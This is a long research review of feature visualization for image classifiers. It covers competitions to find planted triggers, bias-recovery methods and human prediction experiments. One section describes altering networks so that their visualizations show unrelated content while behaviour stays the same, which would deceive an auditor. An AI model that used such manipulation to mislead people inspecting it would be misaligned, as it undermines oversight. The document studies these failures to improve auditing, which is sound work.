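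The ranking appears in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Yun's team won and set a new record by retraining BigGAN with an added term to stop the patch from resembling the target class. Moore's team came second, although Casper and colleagues considered its pictures the most realistic. The team made a patch from pixels, used CLIP to describe it in words, and had a diffusion model redraw it using the description. Nicolson came third with a method that produces only words, and Tagade and Rumbelow came last with a pixel search that used very weak priors.

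Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the unit's output tended to obscure the planted trigger behind stronger features of the ordinary class. The problem was still visible after they changed the objective and encouraged the pictures to differ from one another. Their method has no generator that could hide the trigger, so in this case the search for the strongest response hides it.

The competition also included four secret triggers, all of them objects. Entrants had no list of options to choose from. They could use any method and submit one guess per trigger.

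| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, retrained BigGAN | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson, words only | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team, diffusion | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, weak priors | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, selected photographs | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

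These results are better than the multiple-choice scores might suggest, especially as the secret triggers fooled the network in only 18% to 40% of photographs. But the two perfect entries compared the altered network with a clean one. This helps separate the planted trigger from everything else the unit responds to, but researchers studying an ordinary network don't have a clean copy that differs only in the feature they are looking for. The perfect score for a method without pictures suggests that the comparison may matter as much as the generator.

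A wrong guess may still identify something the network responds to. The potted plant made the network output "punching bag", and Nguyen (not the lead author of the 2016 work) guessed boxing gloves. The network may well have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from its ordinary training photographs.

### Recovering known biases

In October 2025, Carnemolla and colleagues tested their prompt search method, DEXTER, on classifiers with biased training data rather than a planted trigger. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the people labelled blond are men.

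DEXTER searched for one word at a time to complete "a picture of a …". Over four runs it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words names a bird. For blond people it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", but only "woman" and "girl" point to the known bias.

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier relies on scenery if the pictures contain only scenery. Stable Diffusion might also draw gulls in a harbour, and the classifier could then be responding to the gulls. Running the same search on a classifier trained on balanced combinations of birds and backgrounds would help to rule this out.

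Carnemolla and colleagues tested instead whether the words helped correct the bias. They used CLIP to compare the words with the training photographs, sorted the photographs into groups, and trained a new classifier to do well on every group. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
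| Correct group labels supplied | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| LADDER, which analyses the training data | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| B2T, which captions misclassified photographs | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER does about as well as methods that find the bias by examining photographs, but all the corrected classifiers score within about three points of one another, including the one given the right groups. The scores show that DEXTER's words are good enough to sort the photographs, but not whether each word accurately describes what the classifier responds to. DEXTER finds the words without training data, although sorting the photographs and retraining the classifier require some.

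Another test is closer in design to the 2016 experiment. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. The training data for one had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The data for the other had more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one. DEXTER made 50 pictures for each class, and a language model captioned them and wrote a report on possible biases.

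According to the reports on the biased classifier, men were slightly overrepresented among the young and women predominated among the old. Neither report on the balanced classifier described a gender bias. The generator was the same throughout, and the bias ran in opposite directions for the two ages, so a general tendency of Stable Diffusion to draw men or women cannot explain the pattern. However, the result rests on only four reports.

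The same reports claimed biases that nobody had planted. Those for the biased classifier mentioned skin tone for both age groups, and the one for older people said the pictures looked too youthful. These claims could reflect something the classifier learned by accident, Stable Diffusion's own tendencies, or the language model's learned associations about bias. Pictures made without the classifier's guidance would help show how much came from Stable Diffusion.

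One hundred people rated how well the reports reflected whether a classifier had a gender bias, giving an average of 4.01 out of 5. They already knew whether the classifier was biased, so the ratings don't show whether people could discover a bias from the reports. Carnemolla and colleagues also compared each report with one written from the training photographs and found an average text similarity of 0.90. This number is hard to interpret without the similarity between reports on different classifiers, because all the reports follow the same template and discuss similar subjects.

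They also checked whether the language model's descriptions matched what a classifier responds to. For 30 ImageNet classes, they took the most prominent visual cue from each report, added it to a plain prompt naming the class, and generated 100 pictures. The average share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended class rose from 65% to 81%. The share rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

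This test is useful because it can prove a description wrong. But a cue can also help by specifying what Stable Diffusion should draw. The share for "space bar" rose from 6% to 57%, perhaps because the phrase alone doesn't make clear that the picture should show a keyboard. Separating these effects would require adding or removing the cue while keeping the rest of the picture the same.

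## What a most activating image can and cannot prove

The tests with planted triggers show that visualizations can lead people to the right answer, but they don't show when this will happen. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ask in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023) whether anything guarantees that it will. They tested visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method, which doesn't use a generator, so applying their results to generated images requires some inference.

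A most activating image proves that the unit reaches a certain activation for that image, and that is enough to refute some claims. For instance, face neurons responded strongly to some images without faces, which refutes the claim that they respond strongly only to faces. It is much less clear whether we can infer from such an image how the unit responds to other images.

### Altered networks

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes a slightly different failure. If $m(u)$ is the visualization of unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ means that two units behave alike, the method is unreliable when

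$$\exists\, u, v: \quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and } \ u \not\sim v$$

In the formula, units that behave differently share a visualization. In the verbal definition, units that behave alike have different visualizations.

Altered networks can show both failures at once. For example, a unit can respond normally to photographs of feathers while its visualization shows a donut, so it behaves like the original feather unit but shares a visualization with the donut unit. Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) so that the visualizations of its output units showed unrelated content. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy.

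The altered networks also almost always gave the same answers as the originals on less familiar photographs. The altered Inception-V1 did so for 99.52% of photographs in ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, and for 98.62% of those in NINCO, a collection of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The altered ResNet-50 did so for every photograph in both collections.

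Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, independently replaced visualizations with unrelated images in several other networks. Natural exemplars stayed largely the same, but Bareeva and colleagues note that Nanfack and colleagues had already shown that those can be manipulated too.

The misleading picture strongly activates the altered unit, so it correctly shows part of the unit's selectivity over all images, but not the part that matters for photographs. This resembles the imagined goldfish unit that responded most strongly to a texture no camera would record, except that here someone added the response on purpose.

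Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator who did not train a network should not rely on feature visualizations to audit it. They also say that deceiving an auditor this way may rarely be plausible in practice, and they describe it mainly to prove that it is possible. Their paper does not estimate how often ordinary training produces units with misleading visualizations.

A generator that draws realistic images should make this kind of deception harder, though this is an inference. The altered network has to behave normally on photographs, so it has less room to behave differently when the search stays close to them. Wang and Ponce found that the fc6 generator's images are much further from ImageNet photographs than BigGAN's are, so the fc6 generator probably offers less protection.

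### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar problem in an unaltered Inception-V1. They argue that if a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They ran the visualizations and photographs through the network and recorded every activation in each layer. For pairs of images, they calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of activations. This compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. They then rescaled the average for each layer:

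$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if visualizations resemble the photographs no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the three correlations were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1.

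In the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. There, a visualization of a cat produced responses about as different from those to cat photographs as a photograph of pizza or an aeroplane did. The scores rose in the last third, and two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but they expect it to match in the layers thought to respond to object parts and more complex concepts. They conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

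Geirhos and colleagues randomly chose ten classes, made ten visualizations for each and compared only some of the possible pairs, because they estimated that comparing all of ImageNet's validation photographs would take about 1,800 years of computing. They tested output units because these have known classes, so the results do not directly cover units in middle layers.

The layout of the pictures may also lower the scores. One layer has 802,816 values, because each channel produces a value at every position. Photographs in ImageNet usually have one object near the centre, while visualizations made without a generator often repeat fragments across the whole picture. The same channels could therefore respond to both but at different positions, and the correlation would count this as a difference. Pooling each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much this matters.

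Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the scores are low simply because visualizations are unlike the network's training images. They recalculated the two reference correlations using photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs in these collections still resembled one another much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. This suggests that a modest shift away from the training data is not enough to explain the low scores. But both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, while each visualization was compared with an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class would match the visualization test more closely.

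The low scores in early layers are stronger evidence against using visualizations to explain how a network reaches its answer than against using them to show what an output unit responds to. An output unit depends on the image only through the layer before it, so an early difference that has disappeared by that layer has no effect on the unit.

More recent results suggest that the problem extends beyond Inception-V1, a network from 2014. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) gave class visualizations back to the networks that had produced them. The five networks included three newer designs, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. When the pictures came from a frequency search or MACO, neither of which uses a generator, the networks assigned only 9% to 66% of them to the intended class. These figures show that much of what was in the pictures led the networks towards other classes.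 They don't show that the search failed, because a picture can strongly activate its own unit and still activate another more, as with the hartebeest and the impala.

### Why a realistic picture can pass

Generated pictures would probably do better on the layer comparison, since a convincing picture of a cat for the "cat" unit should score close to 1. Realistic edges and textures alone would not be enough, because a realistic picture of the wrong class should score about 0.

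If Stable Diffusion draws a cat from the word "cat" alone, without any reference to the network being studied, the picture should activate the same units as photographs of cats, although it contains no information about what the network's "cat" unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues recognize this limit and call their comparison between visualizations and photographs a necessary but not sufficient condition. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows, all of them standing on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass this comparison, but viewers could not tell from it that the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

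A simple model shows that irrelevant scenery can even raise the score. Suppose that a layer's activations for a photograph of a zebra are the sum of three unrelated patterns. The stripes produce a pattern with variance 1, the grass produces another with variance 1, and everything peculiar to that photograph produces a third with variance 2. Two such photographs share the first two patterns, so their correlation is $2/4 = 0.5$. A picture with stripes and grass, and nothing else, correlates with each photograph at

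$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.71$$

A picture of stripes alone correlates with each photograph at only $1/(\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{4}) = 0.5$. If photographs of other classes have zero correlation with zebra photographs, the score is 1.41 for stripes with grass and 1.00 for stripes alone. The grass raises the score whether or not the unit responds to it.

This could explain an odd result in *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which repeats the layer comparison using visualizations made without a generator. Its search starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. The resulting pictures resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled one another, which corresponds to a score above 1. In the model, this happens when a picture contains what the photographs have in common and little else.

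The method also penalizes hidden-layer activations that differ too much from those of the original photograph, so some of the high similarity is built in. Without the penalty, the results moved towards those of ordinary feature visualization. A strong penalty gave excellent similarity in the early layers but reduced it in the later ones.

Despite these high scores, *Feature Accentuation* contains a clear example of a misleading picture. Altering a photograph of an iguana to increase the activation of the "school bus" unit adds bus-like details to the animal. An observer might conclude that the network detected something like a bus in the original photograph, but that photograph had suppressed the unit. *Feature Accentuation* recommends adding a map of which areas affected the unit.

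*VITAL* goes further and makes similarity to photographs, rather than high activation of a unit, the goal of the search. It adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of reference photographs, such as photographs of the class or image patches that strongly activate the unit. A good score on the layer comparison would again result partly from the method's design. Görgün and colleagues found that matching activations can bring in irrelevant backgrounds, such as grass in a visualization of a unit that responds to an animal's face. To reduce this, they weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. The need for this correction is evidence that an image can activate a network much as photographs do and still include things the unit doesn't respond to.

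A useful control would be to score pictures made by the same generator with and without guidance from the unit. If an unguided picture of a cat scores as well as a guided one, the high score is not evidence of what the unit responds to. Using the fc6 generator with CaffeNet calls for more caution, because the generator's training already rewarded pictures whose CaffeNet features matched those of photographs.

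### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what we could learn from a perfect visualization method. Suppose every pixel value and every activation lies between 0 and 1, so a unit is a function $f$ from images to numbers in that range. The method returns the most activating image $x_{\max}$, the least activating image $x_{\min}$ and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Most searches provide less, since they can get stuck before reaching either extreme. To count as understanding the unit, a person should be able to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$ from this information.

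A guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never off by more than half the difference between them, even though it ignores what the images show. The theorem shows that, for many kinds of function, no other way of using the extremes is guaranteed to do better.

Consider two units that depend only on the amount of stripes, $s$, and the amount of grass, $g$, each between 0 and 1:

$$f_1 = 0.99\,s + 0.01\,(1 - g), \qquad f_2 = 0.01\,s + 0.99\,(1 - g)$$

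| Image | Activation of $f_1$ | Activation of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no grass | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes and grass | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Grass, no stripes | 0 | 0 |

The unit $f_1$ responds almost entirely to stripes, while $f_2$ responds almost entirely to the absence of grass. Both activate most for stripes without grass and least for grass without stripes, so their visualizations are identical. Most people would probably conclude from the pictures that both units detect stripes. They would then correctly predict how $f_1$ responds to a striped animal on grass, but be badly wrong about $f_2$. Any single prediction for that image must be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the units.

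The general result takes the same form. Let $D$ be any rule that turns the two extremes into a prediction for every image. For any function $f$ of a given kind, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues also consider the easier task of predicting whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table lists what they prove under different assumptions about the unit.

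| What we know about the function | Can we predict its values, even roughly? | Can we predict which extreme a value is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes average error on some data | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
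| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the extremes do not guarantee a correct prediction, though a prediction may still happen to be right. Some entries have exceptions. For convex functions, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half. For weighted sums, some positions of the extremes determine the whole function, though not those in the stripes example.

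The entry about a limited rate of change is the most relevant to real networks. The proof for most of the other kinds compares two functions along a line from the least to the most activating image. One function stays at the minimum until halfway and then rises to the maximum, while the other rises to the maximum by halfway and stays there. At the midpoint, they differ by the full range. Each has to cover that range in half the distance, which is possible if

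$$2\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \leq L\,\lVert x_{\max} - x_{\min} \rVert$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the function can change. If $L$ is too low for such a steep rise, the extremes say more about the images in between. But vision networks are often very sensitive to small changes in pixels, and researchers seldom know a useful limit on $L$.

### Searching within a generator's range

The theorem concerns a search over all images, but a search with a generator returns only the most activating image in the generator's range, $R$. By inference, the argument still applies to this narrower search.

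Two units can share a most activating image and a least activating image but respond very differently to a third. For any three different images $A$, $B$ and $C$ that the generator can draw, one unit could have an activation of 1 for $A$, falling rapidly to 0 as the image changes, and an activation of 0 for everything else. A second unit could be identical except for another narrow peak, with an activation of 0.99 at $C$. A neural network can compute either function, since both can be piecewise linear. For both units, $A$ is the most activating image the generator can draw and $B$ is one of the least activating, but their activations for $C$ are 0 and 0.99. Restricting the search to realistic images doesn't help, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ can all be realistic.

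The restriction also leaves out images the generator cannot produce. If two units differ only in their responses to images outside $R$, knowing their activations on every image in $R$ would not be enough to tell them apart.

A generator could help if it places the visualization close to the photographs whose activations we want to predict. If a photograph is at a distance $\delta$ from the most activating generated image $x_R$, and the activation cannot change faster than $L$, then

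$$a(x) \geq a(x_R) - L\delta$$

When $L\delta$ is small, the photograph must also activate the unit strongly. But two pictures that look alike to a person can be far apart pixel by pixel, so this guarantee probably covers very few photographs. Measuring distance in a network's features would bring similar pictures closer together, but we would then need to know how fast the unit's activation can change with that distance. Realism may well improve predictions on average, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

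### How often the worst case occurs

The main objection to the theorem is that it describes a worst case. It proves that a misleading function exists, not that training is likely to produce one. This objection is especially important for the entry about networks that minimize average error, because the proof can choose different training data for each function. Someone studying an ImageNet classifier knows what data it learned from and can use that to rule out some possibilities.

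Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple, so there is no obvious reason why training should avoid them. They accept that the likelihood of such functions may depend on the data, and say that estimating it would require solving large open problems in learning theory. People can predict some units' responses better than chance, which doesn't contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an observer may interpret some units correctly and others incorrectly, with no known way to tell from the visualization which interpretations are correct.

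They also looked for signs that units closer to the simple end of the table are easier to interpret. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle by which it changed direction from step to step. Units with smaller angles early in the search tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36), but the relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no significant relationship. They describe the evidence as very preliminary, which seems right given these mixed results.

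The theorem also assumes that we know only the extremes. In practice, a researcher with access to the network can measure the activation for any image. In the stripes example, one picture of stripes on grass would tell the two units apart. The visualization is still useful for choosing what to test, in this case stripes and grass. A conference poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues similarly recommends using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

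### Many images instead of one

Newer generator methods often produce many pictures of a unit, so the theorem about a single maximum does not apply to them directly. Zhou and colleagues describe activation maximization as "mode-seeking", meaning it looks for a single peak. Their method aims to draw images from the tilted distribution $q_\beta$, which also includes images with weaker activations.

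In principle, this distribution contains far more information than the extremes do. Taking the logarithm of its definition and rearranging gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \frac{\log Z(\beta)}{\beta}$$

The last term is the same for every image, so if we knew the prior $p$, the strength $\beta$ and the exact probability of every image under $q_\beta$, we could calculate the unit's activation on every image the prior can produce, up to an added constant. Two units could have the same tilted distribution only if their activations differed by a constant on all those images, and units that behave alike on all of them must have the same distribution. An ideal version of the method would therefore avoid both failures that Geirhos and colleagues call unreliability, as long as the prior covers the images we care about.

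Real methods are far from this ideal because they produce too few pictures to determine the exact probability of an image. If one kind of image makes up 1% of the tilted distribution, the chance that it does not appear is $0.99^{4} \approx 96\%$ with four pictures and $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ with a hundred. Two units that differ only in how they respond to something rare will therefore often produce sets of pictures that look the same.

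Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks. Similarly, the nine natural photographs that activate a unit most don't determine how it responds to a tenth.

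## Whether the images help people predict a unit

People might usually be able to work out how a unit behaves from its most activating images, but nothing guarantees that they can. Testing this requires experiments with people. Such experiments have measured preference, agreement or prediction, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

Preference is how good people find a picture, for example how realistic it looks or how well it fits a word. Agreement is whether people who see the same pictures describe them in the same way. Prediction is whether someone who has seen a unit's pictures can tell how the unit will respond to a new image. Only prediction bears directly on faithfulness, because in a *prediction task* the experimenter compares the person's answer with the unit's measured activation for the new image. Ratings and descriptions are based only on the pictures, so they would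 be the same if the pictures had come from a different unit or from no unit at all.

### Ratings

In their main study, Augustin and colleagues showed people counterfactuals, which are photographs altered until a classifier gives a different answer, rather than pictures of neurons. Participants compared counterfactuals made with Stable Diffusion to ones from an older diffusion method. They judged 76% of the Stable Diffusion pictures realistic, against 40% of the older ones, and said that 81% showed meaningful features of the new class, against 64%. They preferred the Stable Diffusion picture in 59.5% of cases and the older one in 18.1%. People can answer all of these questions without knowing anything about the classifier.

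In a 2025 study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge pictures from their VITAL method and from rival methods, none of which used an image generator. The volunteers first rated, from 1 to 5, how well pictures of ten class units fitted the class names. They then rated how well pictures of units inside the network matched patches of photographs that strongly activate those units. In both parts, VITAL's pictures received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as those from the other methods.

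Görgün and colleagues point out that the class name reveals what the picture should show. VITAL works by imitating the network's activations on patches like those used in the comparison, so a high score there mainly shows that the imitation succeeded.

In the last part, people described a picture in their own words without knowing the class, and a text model scored how close each description came to the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics from the network. At the fifth percentile, VITAL's pictures scored close to 0.5, against 0.25 for the others. Hiding the name makes this a much better test of whether people can tell what the pictures show. But the score still depends on matching the class name, so if a "lawn mower" unit responded mainly to grass, a faithful picture of grass would score badly.

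### Clear pictures and shared descriptions

In a 2026 pilot study, Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models about generator-made pictures of units. The study used 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3. For each feature and each method, raters saw four pictures without the method's name, wrote a short description of what the pictures had in common, and scored them from 1 to 4, with higher scores for a clearer shared concept and more informative pictures.

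Zhou and colleagues measured agreement by converting the descriptions into points with CLIP's text encoder and calculating how far apart the points lay, giving more weight to descriptions with high scores. A smaller spread means closer agreement.

| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite | Spread of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.2917 |
| DiffExplainer (prompt search) | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.2643 |
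| Guided diffusion | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.2505 |

Human raters scored guided diffusion almost a full point above the other methods, a large gap on a scale from 1 to 4. Images from all the methods activated the feature to a similar degree, so stronger activation doesn't explain the gap. Both AI raters also scored guided diffusion highest, but their scores can't substitute for human ones. Gemini scored MACO well above prompt search, while the human raters scored the two almost equally.

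Agreement improved much less than clarity. The spread of the descriptions was only 5% smaller for guided diffusion than for prompt search, and 14% smaller than for MACO. Without the spread for descriptions of unrelated pictures, it is hard to say how much agreement this represents. The scoring may also favour realism, since a sharp, photograph-like image is more "visually informative" than a murky one regardless of how well either shows the feature. Removing the method's name doesn't fully hide which method made an image, because MACO's pictures look nothing like photographs.

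A larger study could fix these problems and still provide little evidence about faithfulness. In the stripes example with strong steering, about six out of ten sets of four pictures would have grass in every picture. Raters would reasonably write "striped animals on grassland", agree with one another, and give a high score for clarity, even though half of their description would reflect the prior. Adding more raters would not reveal this, because they would all see the same pictures.

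The descriptions would be more useful if they were treated as predictions and tested. Someone could collect photographs that show stripes without grass and grass without stripes, and measure the feature's activation on both, much as Carnemolla and colleagues tested their descriptions on a classifier. Zhou and colleagues already have written descriptions of a hundred features, so they could next measure how well those descriptions predict activations.

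### Choosing between two photographs

The best-known prediction task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). They studied channels of Inception-V1 using Olah and colleagues' method, which does not use an image generator. They say nobody had previously measured how well people could predict activations inside a network, rather than its final answers.

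In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activate it strongly and some that activate it weakly. The participant also saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each group, and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. They rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and then learned the right answer. The reference images were either synthetic or natural, and a control condition had none.

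Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82±4% of trials with synthetic images and 92±2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors, and guessing would give 50%). Without reference images, they were close to chance. The synthetic images clearly carried information about the channels, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. When people chose correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and far more often very confident.

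A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed these findings. Experts, who were familiar with neural networks or feature visualizations, did no better than lay participants. Natural images were again more helpful than the visualizations in most layers, from those that detect colours and stripes to those that detect parts of objects. They were also more helpful for channels chosen because their visualizations looked especially easy to interpret. Participants scored slightly higher on these channels than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

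When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65±5% for synthetic images and 73±4% for natural ones. Papers often show just one picture per unit, so these figures may better reflect how much a published visualization helps a reader. Even these figures probably overstate the benefit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to make people do as well as possible. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Telling a strong response from a moderate one should be harder, but the study doesn't measure that.

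### Right answers for the wrong reason

The natural images also had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the photographs people had to judge, so anything that tends to appear alongside the relevant feature would appear in both. People could therefore answer correctly even with a false idea of what the unit responds to.

In the stripes example, someone who wrongly concludes that the stripe unit detects grass would still pick the right photograph 80% of the time. Grass appears in 90% of striped photographs and 30% of the others. Given a striped photograph and a plain one, they pick whichever has grass, and guess if both or neither do. In $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$ of pairs, only the striped photograph has grass, so they pick correctly. In $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 34\%$ of pairs, both or neither have grass, and guessing gets half of those right.

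Now suppose the test uses two versions of one photograph of a striped animal on grass, one with the stripes covered and the other with the grass covered. The table gives the expected accuracy for three people with different ideas of what the unit responds to.

| What the person thinks excites the unit | Two different photographs | One photograph with stripes or grass covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 100% | 100% |
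| Grass | 80% | 0% |
| Stripes and grass, equally | 98.5% | 50% |

The last row, which matters most for generated images, describes a person who has correctly learned that the unit responds to stripes but also wrongly thinks it responds to grass, which the generator added. This person is almost perfect at choosing between two photographs, but no better than chance at choosing between the stripes and the grass within one image. The numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence that anyone in the study reasoned this way. But the example shows that someone could score 82% or 92% with a seriously mistaken idea of what excites the unit. A task in which people choose between parts of the same image is much harder to pass by accident.

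### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task of this type to test the argument that synthesis can settle cases like the lawn mower. If it can, people who have seen optimized images should be better at predicting how a unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden.

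The network was again Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels on each side. They tried every position, then kept the version with the lowest activation and the version with the highest. Participants saw both and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images:

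- nine synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method;
- nine natural exemplars;
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four synthetic images;
- natural exemplars with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit;
- no reference images.

Without images, people were right 60±3% of the time, presumably because they could guess that a unit responds to the main object and not to an empty patch of sky. Synthetic images raised this by only about 8 points, to 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures), with a margin of 4 points. Natural, mixed and blurred images all gave 66% or 67%, and synthetic images had no significant advantage over any of them.

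Natural exemplars no longer had the large lead they had in the earlier task. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the earlier task online, with some of the same units, and natural images again helped more, so the change must come from the task rather than the switch from a laboratory to online workers. This fits the idea that part of the natural images' lead came from scenery and other things that often appear with the relevant feature, which help people choose between two photographs but not between two versions of the same scene.

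The covering task may also be too hard for any set of images to make much difference. The results with blurred images suggest this, because those images showed people exactly which patch mattered in each exemplar and accuracy was still no higher. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored in the same range as the online workers. Perhaps some units respond to things that people can't identify from nine images of any kind, or a square often covers only part of what the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the unit, the photograph and how much the covered patch contributed to the activation.

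The second square is placed where it reduces the activation least, which may be a corner of sky that nobody would expect to matter. The task therefore also doesn't always make people choose between stripes and grass. In that case, someone who wrongly thinks the unit responds to grass would see grass in both versions and might still choose correctly, because the stripes are missing from one of them. A low score is good evidence that people don't understand a unit, but they could score high while still believing that it responds to irrelevant context.

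### Newer networks

Fel and colleagues ran a similar study in September 2023 with the networks VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They compared MACO (with and without its transparency mask), Olah and colleagues' method, and a control group that saw no pictures. The 174 people in the analysis each completed 57 trials. All the units were class outputs, such as "broccoli", "llama" and "computer mouse".

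A pilot study showed that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of trials. When the squares were placed by Zimmermann and colleagues' rule, even people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time, because the harmless square often landed on the background and made the answer obvious. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object, which makes the task closer to a choice between two plausible causes.

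The results are differences in log-odds, averaged over the three networks. MACO without the mask beat the control by 0.92, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. A person who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right 79% of the time with them. MACO with the mask beat the control by 0.69, which would bring the same person to 75%. Both versions also beat Olah and colleagues' method, which was not significantly better than showing no pictures. The mask, which is meant to direct attention to the important parts of a picture, made no significant difference.

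Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and the older method does not. Their comparison of the methods is convincing as an average across the three networks. It is weaker evidence about deeper models in particular, because their analysis assumed that each method helped equally with all of them, including VGG16, an older and simpler design. They chose this analysis over one that let the benefit vary by network because it fitted slightly better, but the two scores were almost identical (11,481 and 11,482). People found the ViT harder to predict than either of the other networks.

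Testing class outputs limits what the result can show about faithfulness. A person who recognizes broccoli in the visualization will choose the version of the photograph with more visible broccoli, and will usually be right. The word "broccoli" might have worked just as well. A group that saw only the class name would have shown how much the pictures added. Its score would also have been a useful estimate of how well people would do with pictures from a generator that draws broccoli without using the network.

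The exclusions were also a small problem. Fel and colleagues removed 17 people who scored significantly below chance (about 21 or fewer correct answers in 57 trials). Most of them had probably misread the instructions, but anyone the pictures had consistently misled would also have scored below chance. Researchers studying misleading pictures should therefore check why people scored so low before removing them.

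In 2025, Görgün and colleagues followed the same general procedure with 42 people and a ResNet50, using four class units and nine units inside the network.

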